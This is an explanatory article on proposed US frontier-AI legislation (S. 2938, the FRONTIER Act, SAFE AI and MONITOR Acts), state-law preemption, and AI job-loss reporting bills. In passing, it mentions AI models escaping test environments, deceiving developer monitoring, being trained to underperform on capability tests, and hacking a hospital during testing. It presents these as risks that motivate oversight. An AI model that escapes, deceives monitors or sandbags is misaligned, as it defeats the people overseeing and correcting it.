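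Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and deception that undermines its developer's monitoring and seriously increases catastrophic risk. Developers would not have to report deception in a test designed to provoke it.

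The bill doesn't define "loss of control". If a model escaped its test environment for ten minutes and did no damage, its developer could argue that it had nothing to report. The omission is surprising because escapes like this helped prompt the bill, though the Under Secretary could perhaps define the term in guidance.

Large developers would also be legally required to write and follow a framework that explains how they set risk thresholds, test their models, protect the weights, and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents. But the bill sets no limit on acceptable risk, and a company could weaken its framework as long as it published a justification within 30 days.

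About every three months, large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. S. 2938 would let testers examine those models too, but its ban would cover only releasing models to outsiders.

### Who would check the checkers?

The yearly audit checks only whether a large developer has followed its own framework, so a company could pass by setting itself an easy standard, as with the White House Accord.

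Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy.

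The verifier would apply an odd standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. On a simple calculation, the expected loss is $50 billion, so the model would pass, although few people would accept a 1% chance of a disaster that size. A verifier could give more weight to disasters, but the bill doesn't require it, so two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

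The company would choose its own verifier and would have a reason to prefer a lenient one. As a partial safeguard, Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. Losing the licence would be a verifier's main risk, because the bill would protect it from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

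A company would have 14 days to respond to a verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then say whether the response was adequate. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting the recommendations. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrections are mandatory, and those rules would largely determine how binding the recommendations are.

Verification would also start late. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first verifier six months after that, companies would then have a year to hire one. The first report could come six months later, two and a half years after the bill became law.

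### Fines and emergency orders

Most violations of the FRONTIER Act would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day, though a large developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day. S. 2938 would make $1 million a day the minimum fine. That is a small sum for the biggest companies, since one with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. An injunction would probably worry them more, because a court can punish a company that ignores one. The US attorney general could go to court, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports.

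The strongest part of the bill is the power to issue emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has these steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
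2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, which lasts up to 90 days. Each renewal needs new findings.
4. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise.

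Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape it by slightly changing and renaming the model.

The same section would also limit the government, because it would be the only power any federal official, including the president, could use to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons from any official who imposed or lifted such a restriction. In *Check Before Launch*, the think tank Third Way complains that the administration lifted export restrictions on an Anthropic model without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe. However, officials could not use other legal powers if this one proved too slow or too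 narrow.

The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which might be too narrow. That definition fits a model that is breaking into power stations. It fits less well if a model makes it slightly easier every month for someone to build a biological weapon, even though that could eventually kill more people.

### One model under both bills

Suppose a company with $8 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending over three years trains a new model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The model can substantially help a novice make a dangerous virus. Assume whichever bill applies has been fully in force for some time.

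S. 2938 would require a company to give the Energy Department its model's weights for testing. If federal testers found a problem, they would tell the company and recommend stronger safeguards, but the company could ignore them and release the model without paying a fine. A company that refused to hand over the weights could not release the model, and 90 days of refusal would cost it at least $90 million.

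The FRONTIER Act would have the company test its own model, and would not require a federal tester to examine it before release. If the company's staff found a problem and its framework ruled out releasing a model with that problem, release would be illegal and the attorney general could seek an injunction. If the framework allowed release, the company could go ahead but would have to disclose the test results, at least to the government. If the company's verifier concluded that the model posed an imminent danger, it would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could halt the model.

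The FRONTIER Act seems to work less well if the company's staff miss the problem, because the verifier might not notice it for months. By then, thousands of people could have used the model. If the company had published the weights, an order could not recall the copies.

S. 2938 would be better than the FRONTIER Act at finding a dangerous model but worse at stopping one. The bills differ more for small developers. A developer with $40 million in revenue would go through the same federal testing as a much larger one under S. 2938, but would have no auditor or verifier under the FRONTIER Act.

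### How far have the bills moved?

Neither bill has become law, and both lapse on 3 January 2027. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act was one of them.

The Senate also made little progress. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. As with the data-centre bills, the blocked attempts do not show how most senators would vote.

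In July, other members proposed a simpler power in a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill followed what *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as an "unprecedented" cyber incident. The FRONTIER Act came out the same week and includes a similar power with many more limits.

### Stronger plans in November and December

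On 19 November, Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said companies should "show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use.

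By 4 December there was a discussion draft, and Adam Schiff, who sponsors one of the data-centre bills, had introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's name on it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

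| Plan | Who would test models? | Would a model have to meet a federal standard or get approval? | Could the government stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | No | Only if the developer refused to take part |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers, with outside auditors and verifiers | No | Yes, in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | No | Yes |
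| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Yes, approval before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, federal safety standards | Yes |

The MONITOR Act is the real licensing bill, because the developer in the example could not release its model until the regulator approved it. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company, a step that some companies already supported. Hashim and colleagues think his bill would in effect write into law the administration's current approach, which relies on voluntary reviews.

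Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. Officials would set safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a model that looked unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models unintentionally harmed other people. If a model broke into a hospital's computers during a test, for example, the hospital would have a clearer right to sue than it has now.

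The draft also covers AI that helps build its own successors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could order a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grew or the resources it put into developing them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

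A limit on inputs would be much easier to enforce than a limit on abilities, because an inspector can count chips and hours of computing. Measuring how quickly a model's abilities are growing requires choosing the right tests, and a company could dispute the choice or train its models to do badly on the tests.

The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timing. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the other rules would take 18 months to come into force, so if the president signed the bill in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. Hashim and colleagues call that "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI, although the July FRONTIER Act's verifiers could take even longer to report.

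The draft is also the least settled of these plans. Beyer said its sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. It had no bill number in early December, so its sponsors will probably have to introduce it in the next Congress.

### What did Anthropic propose?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September 2026 calling on the industry to slow down. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed what a federal law should contain:

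- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing
- evaluators inside frontier laboratories
- a government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause. Most of these ideas have a counterpart in the bills. The July FRONTIER Act provides for risk assessments and a power to stop training, and the SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies. None of the bills appears to include a fixed waiting period, though CAISI could perhaps impose something similar through its limits on growth.

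The waiting period would be hard to apply. Someone would have to decide when a model was "much stronger" than the last one and what counts as helping to build the next. A company that already uses AI for most of its programming could not easily keep the new model out of that work for three months. But unlike an audit every six months, a wait would give evaluators time to find a model's flaws before they affected its successor.

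David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Leading companies can do this by supporting rules they can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot.

The charge is plausible for some of these rules. A licence requirement or a long federal test could cost a start-up months of sales, while a company with several models already on the market would keep earning. The charge is much less plausible for the FRONTIER Act, which puts its most expensive duties on the companies with the most revenue. A waiting period would also hurt the leading developers most, including Anthropic.

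There is better evidence that Anthropic tried to shape the law in its favour by proposing weaker rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

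If that criticism is right, the danger was that a company would write rules too weak to restrain itself, rather than rules too strict for its rivals. Amodei's November proposals partly answer the criticism because they include a power to block training. A company's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad, and members of Congress can judge each provision by what it would do.

### Are the bills too weak?

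Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the July FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Purser praised its auditing provisions but still wanted changes. AVERI has an interest in auditing, but it had criticised an earlier draft.

Third Way wants a mandatory review of frontier models before the public can use them. It argues that arbitrary decisions slow innovation and undermine trust. This helps answer people who think any review is too strict, because without a legal process there may be sudden, unexplained restrictions rather than none. But if a review took 60 days, patients and businesses would wait that much longer for every improvement, including those from the many models that turned out to be safe.

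The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to relying on private verifiers because, as its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out, a private market for this work does not yet exist. The group wants the government to do the checking first and gradually hand it over to private firms as good ones appear. That would avoid the delay in the FRONTIER Act, but the government would need to hire people who can earn far more at AI companies. The July bill would at least monitor the market for verifiers by requiring a yearly report to Congress on how many there are and how independent they are of the industry.

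The July bill also does not protect employees who report violations. Outsiders would often depend on these employees, because a verifier can only examine risks it knows to look for, and a company's staff usually see a problem first.

Another flaw, which would get worse with time, is that the new Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but never lower it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the aim is to cover the developers whose work creates catastrophic risk. But as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computation. If a model with dangerous abilities needed 2 × 10^26 operations this year and half as many next year, and the trend continued, a developer could build one the year after that without being covered.

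## Why does overriding state AI law divide the people who want federal oversight?

The FRONTIER Act would put federal duties on AI developers and, in return, limit what states can require of them. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. Many people who want Congress to regulate frontier models dislike this bargain because three states have already passed laws on these models and Congress has passed none.

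The state laws at issue are California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Only the Illinois law also requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A federal law could replace most of these duties, but it could also stop the states from ever adding to them.

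### Ceilings and floors

A federal ceiling stops states from setting stricter rules than Congress has, while a federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. States differ on the deadline for reporting a serious incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

- If Congress set a ceiling of 15 days, New York could not enforce its 72-hour deadline, and developers could take 12 days longer to report.
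- If Congress set a floor of 72 hours, developers covered by California's law would have to report 12 days sooner. New York could keep its deadline or cut it to 24 hours.

A company that faces two deadlines can comply with both by meeting the shorter one. If a state law requires something that federal law forbids, federal law overrides it even when Congress has set only a minimum standard.

### From a moratorium to a bargain

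The first big attempt at preemption offered supporters of oversight no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked. In 2025, House Republicans added to a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state rules that limited or regulated AI models and systems. Its supporters in the Senate later offered to shorten it to five years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

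That vote overstates how many senators opposed preemption. The five-year compromise had collapsed when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had helped negotiate it, withdrew her support. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, then joined almost every other senator in voting to remove it. Blackburn has since proposed her own national AI framework.

House Republican leaders tried again late in 2025 to pass the moratorium on state AI laws, this time by adding it to the defence bill, and gave up in early December. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members who disliked the moratorium would have had to accept it or vote against the whole bill.

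On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that no federal agency can either, and has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

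The order also asked for a proposal to Congress, which the White House published in March 2026. This framework called for a light national standard and said states should not regulate AI development, because that development crosses state lines. States would have kept their general laws on fraud and child protection, their planning rules for data centres and control over their own use of AI. The White House also opposed a new federal regulator, so people who wanted strong oversight would have got little in exchange for giving up state AI laws.

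### What would the Great American AI Act have frozen?

Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed her. On 4 June 2026 they released the 269-page draft that later became the FRONTIER Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed it.

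The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have barred states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before release, such as choosing training goals, training and testing the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

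The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the effect on particular laws:

- The draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, by putting similar duties into federal law.
- It would override California's AB 2013, which makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data. Only frontier developers would have federal transparency duties.
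- It would override part of California's SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. A federal agency would write voluntary standards instead.
- It would spare laws on how people use or sell AI after release. It would also spare general laws on subjects such as civil rights, copyright and consumer privacy, and ordinary lawsuits over defective products.

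Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. In either case, the state could no longer enforce its own version, so "federalize" makes the treatment of the three frontier laws sound gentler than it is.

States would still have had a part in enforcement, because a state attorney general who signed up could sue a developer for breaking the federal audit rules. But the state's case would have to pause if the US attorney general then sued over the same violations. A federal government that wanted to be lenient with a company could take over the case and settle it cheaply.

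### Would the draft have overridden more than its sponsors said?

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the draft would have overridden many more laws than those on Trahan's list. No existing federal preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. Bullock expects them to consider what a law does as well as its stated subject.

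He cites a Supreme Court precedent on pig slaughter. Federal law bars states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of certain meat instead. The Court struck down the ban because it effectively told slaughterhouses how to operate. By the same reasoning, a state could not get around the draft's limit on state law by barring companies from offering a chatbot unless they had trained it in a particular way.

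Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law that bans developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He concludes the same about Colorado's replacement for its algorithmic bias law and some California privacy rules. He is less sure about child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's. These laws apply to the companies that run chatbots, but a company might have to change how it trains the model to comply.

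The ceiling would also have covered every AI model, while the federal transparency duties would have applied only to frontier developers. A developer with revenue of $50 million or less would not have counted as one, however powerful its model. The invented start-up from the previous section, with $40 million in revenue, would have had no federal transparency duties, and no state could have imposed its own.

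The ceiling would have applied as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have had up to a year to hire their first federal auditor. Both the ceiling and the audit section would have expired three years after enactment, so Illinois would have lost its own audits for three years and had federal ones for perhaps two.

Trahan's office presented the three-year limit as a way to keep Congress engaged. The limit would have put some pressure on both sides, since companies would have wanted to keep the ceiling on state law and safety groups would have wanted to keep the duties. But Congress could have renewed the ceiling without the duties.

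### Who rejected the draft?

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". That criticism is as much about the draft's federal duties as about its preemption of state law.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun advertising in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, to urge her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

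Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he objected that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law, and that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection. State lawmakers also feared losing their power to regulate AI, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

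Bullock also opposed the draft, although he considered it the best published federal plan for frontier safety. He would have accepted a bill that replaced state laws on audits, transparency and incident reports one for one with strong federal versions. He thought most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral.

The White House, by contrast, was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). So some critics thought the draft overrode too much state law, and others thought it required too much of developers.

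### How did the FRONTIER Act change the ceiling?

The bill that Obernolte introduced seven weeks later comes much closer to Bullock's one-for-one trade. It limits state law in three areas, all concerned with catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits or verifies them, and which incidents they report to governments. It also replaces the draft's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents with the 72 hours that New York and Illinois use.

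States could still protect children from AI, regulate the people and businesses that use it, and set rules for their own governments. California's AB 2013 would probably survive, because it concerns training data in general and not catastrophic risk. The Texas and Colorado laws would probably survive too.

However, the new limit on state law has no end date. A state that thought the federal audits were too weak in 2032 still could not order its own unless Congress changed the law.

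The wording also leaves unclear what would happen to the three frontier laws. States could not "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas, but the bill does not define "new". If it means obligations created after the bill becomes law, SB 53 would survive as it stands, but California could not add to it. If it means obligations that go beyond the federal ones, California could not enforce the parts of SB 53 that are stricter than the FRONTIER Act.

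The second reading could leave another gap. Large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and in the meantime they could argue that California's requirement to have a safety framework was already void. Congress could fix this by keeping state laws in force until the matching federal duty begins.

States might keep more power than the sponsors intended. The bill does not clearly bar a state from banning the release of models with certain dangerous abilities, or from requiring developers to be able to shut a model down, because such laws are not about disclosure, auditing or incident reports. Developers would probably challenge these laws, though. A state might also struggle to enforce the ban, because it could not order an outside audit to find out whether a model had those abilities.

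Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases. This is decent evidence that narrower preemption of state law can win over critics, although the sponsors had also strengthened the auditing and reporting rules.

### What do the other frontier bills do about state law?

S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill on federal testing, has no clause overriding state law. The plans House members proposed in November, including the SAFE AI Act, reportedly leave stronger state laws in force, so they would set only a federal minimum.

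| Proposal | What states could not do | How long the limit would last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforce most laws that regulate AI | Ten years, later cut to five |
| S. 2938 | No express limit | Not applicable |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Specifically regulate the development of any AI model | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Add duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | No end date |
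| House plans, November 2026 | Reportedly nothing, if their laws are stronger than the federal one | Not settled |

If New York decided in 2028 to require outside experts to test every frontier model before release, the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would both prevent it, but the November plans, as reported, would allow it.

### The case for one national standard

Obernolte and Trahan argue that developers build the most advanced models in one state and people use them in all 50, so people's protection should not depend on where they live. A single standard would also spare developers from following 50 sets of rules. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they add that a framework needs support from both parties to survive changes of government.

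So far there is little evidence that different state rules on frontier models are a heavy burden. Bullock describes the transparency rules in the three state laws as substantially identical. The laws differ in some details, such as reporting deadlines, the size of repeat fines and the ownership information that New York and Illinois require companies to file. Handling these differences is a minor cost for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI.

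The burden could grow if more states pass laws and those laws differ. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and countries still disagree about definitions and scope, and that small differences in both have often held up legislation. The case for uniformity is also stronger for general AI rules, which affect many smaller companies, than for rules that apply to a handful of frontier developers.

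In June, OpenAI proposed its own version of the bargain, "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The proposal suggests that at least one leading developer can accept much of what the states require, and that the present rules are not very demanding. That is why safety groups want states to be free to strengthen them.

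A better argument for a federal law is that states lack the staff and expertise to supervise frontier developers. Illinois will let companies choose and pay their auditors, and its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. He also points to Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing only a cursory safety framework. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal AI testing body, up from the current $15 million.

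This is good evidence that Congress should act, but not that it should stop states from acting too. A federal law that set minimum standards and let states go further could create the same expert agency and licensed auditors. The argument for blocking stricter state laws is mostly political. Obernolte and other Republicans may not support the duties otherwise, and a slightly worse law would do more than no law.

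### The case for keeping state laws

Opponents of a ceiling reply that only state laws now bind frontier developers specifically, and that Congress has a poor record of replacing such laws. Carson told Roll Call that states had been a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Privacy law fits his account, since by 2025 about 20 states had passed general consumer privacy laws and Congress had not passed one.

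State laws have also shaped the federal bills. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. If Congress had passed the 2025 moratorium, California could not have enforced SB 53, and Obernolte and Trahan would have had no working state law to copy.

It is harder to show that these laws have made anyone safer. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and xAI's framework shows how little a company can do and still comply. The present effects of the state laws are a fairly weak reason to defend them, and a strong federal law could easily be worth more.

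Bullock's main concern is that a federal ceiling would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. As AI becomes more capable, he expects states to pass laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. Under a ceiling, only Congress could respond, and it might leave a 2026 law in place long after that law had become inadequate. This is a forecast, but the past two years support it because three large states passed frontier AI laws while Congress debated whether to stop them.

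Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly people expect Congress to update its own law. Those who trust it to act every few years can accept a federal law that bars stricter state rules, in exchange for better auditors and more expertise. Those who expect Congress to pass one law and then stall will want states to remain free to set stricter rules, even if that means waiting longer for any federal law.

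A federal floor would remove companies' main reason to support the bill, because they would have federal duties on top of state ones. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. A floor would leave those laws in place by design.

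## What would the bills on AI and jobs do about displacement?

States also acted on AI and jobs before Congress did, but the main federal jobs bill would leave their laws in place. Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) as S. 3108 on 5 November 2025. It would only require companies to tell the government how many jobs they had cut or created because of AI, without limiting how many they could cut.

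The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a House version in June 2026 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) imposes the same duties as the Senate bill. Neither version appears to have left committee, and both lapse on 3 January 2027.

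### What would companies have to report?

The duty would apply to every publicly traded company and every federal agency. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, they would have to tell the Labor Department how many:

- people they laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work
- people they hired because they had brought in AI
- posts they had decided not to fill because of AI, counting only posts that someone held at some point in the previous quarter
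- people they were retraining because of AI

In each case the change must be "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill does not define. Only jobs in the United States count.

The department would have 180 days from enactment to decide which private companies must also report. It would have to include some with a large workforce, a high value or a big effect on regional or national employment, and keep the reporting burden in proportion to each company's size.

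The department would publish a summary and the underlying data on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website every quarter. It would analyse the net effect on jobs twice a year.

The bill has no penalty for companies that don't comply, whereas fines under the FRONTIER Act could reach $10 million a day. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but a company could defend almost any opinion about why it cut jobs.

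### One company's report

Suppose a publicly traded company has 500 support staff, and one client accounts for 20% of their work. Between January and March, the company installs a chatbot that can handle a quarter of all queries, and it loses the client. It lays off 200 support staff and hires 30 engineers, 20 to run the chatbot and 10 to work on other products.

The company could defend several different answers to the question of how many layoffs were substantially due to AI:

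| How the company reasons | Layoffs it reports |
| --- | --- |
| AI was an important reason for the whole round of cuts | 200 |
| The chatbot took over a quarter of the work of 500 people, and losing the client then removed a fifth of what was left | 125 |
| Losing the client removed the work of 100 people, and the chatbot then took over a quarter of what was left | 100 |
| Losing the client prompted the cuts, and AI only made them larger | 0 |

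A company could report either 125 or 100 from the same facts, depending only on which cause it counts first. Zero would be hard to justify, but without a penalty or an audit, probably nobody would challenge it.

The number of hires to report is also uncertain. The company would report the 20 chatbot engineers, and could add the other 10 if it funded them with savings from the chatbot. The statistics could therefore show either a net loss of 180 jobs or a net gain of 30 for the same quarter.

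The department could narrow this range by defining "substantially", though the bill does not require it to. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked senators in July 2026 for standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

Some job losses would not appear. If the chatbot had led the company to drop a plan for 40 graduate jobs, the company would report nothing, because nobody had held those posts. If the company had ended a contract with an outside call centre, the call centre would have made the layoffs and could blame the lost contract rather than the chatbot.

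The figures might also come out later than the sponsors intended. Each summary covers the disclosures that companies submit "during the quarter", and the department has 60 days from the end of the quarter to publish it. This company would submit its January to March figures in April, by the deadline of the 30th. Read literally, the bill puts them in the summary for April to June, due on 29 August, rather than the one due on 30 May.

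### What happened when New York asked?

New York has asked employers about AI in layoff notices since March 2025. Companies with 50 or more employees must file a notice with the state at least 90 days before a mass layoff, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). The form has a box for "technological innovation or automation", and a company that ticks it must name the technology.

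More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review (2026). Giella also reported none in December 2026, but the wording suggests this count may also cover only the first year.

That result is hard to believe. If one in 20 of those companies had cut jobs because of AI and answered candidly, about eight would have ticked the box. Employers nationwide had publicly cited AI for 54,694 job cuts by November 2025. New York companies may have made few of those cuts, so the national figure does not prove that anyone answered falsely. It does show that some employers will blame AI when they can choose the wording and the audience.

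Companies have a reason to leave the box empty. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) reports that Sarah Rodehorst, whose company sells software to HR departments, told Bloomberg there is "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI. Many companies have boasted of giving routine work to AI, but announcing that it has replaced people is riskier, as Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* points out.

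Some employers may also not know the answer. Companies can take decades to reorganise around a new technology, so a layoff in 2026 may be partly due to software they bought years earlier. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox would be only a formality without clear guidance on what counts.

S. 3108 would cover more than New York's form does, because it counts small layoffs and some unfilled posts as well as mass layoffs. But like the form, it relies on employers to answer honestly, and it doesn't define any more clearly what counts as caused by AI.

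Other states will soon provide more evidence. Connecticut's rule on disclosing AI-related layoffs took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 951, on 30 September, and it takes effect in July 2027. California will publish a statewide summary every quarter. The law leaves existing layoff-notice penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

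New York's legislature has also passed a broader bill, which would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report yearly on AI's effects, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it.

### How many jobs has AI displaced so far?

Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, about 2.6 times as many as a year earlier, Giella reports, citing the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That was 21% of all the cuts the firm counted but less than 0.1% of American jobs. The clearest sign of a wider effect is among young workers. Research led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen relative to their peers, while employment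 among experienced workers in the same fields has been fairly stable, PYMNTS reported. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, told senators in July that this pattern fits slower hiring better than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get a first job, but there is little evidence yet that it has put large numbers of people out of work. Better data could show whether AI caused the slowdown only if it broke down hiring by age and occupation, and S. 3108 would not require either breakdown.

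### Would a reporting duty discourage candour or AI adoption?

New York's experience suggests that the worry about candour is justified. S. 3108 could make publicly traded companies even less candid, because it would require the department to publish the underlying data and would guarantee confidentiality only to private companies. If the department published each company's figures, a newspaper could rank employers by how many people they had replaced. Companies would then want to report few layoffs and plenty of retraining.

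Congress could easily fix part of this by extending the bill's confidentiality rules to every company that reports. Federal statistical agencies normally keep individual companies' answers secret, and the bill already lets the department collect the figures through an existing survey.

Palagashvili suggested linking what companies say in surveys about their use of AI to their hiring and wages, instead of asking them why they cut jobs. She also wanted employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file.

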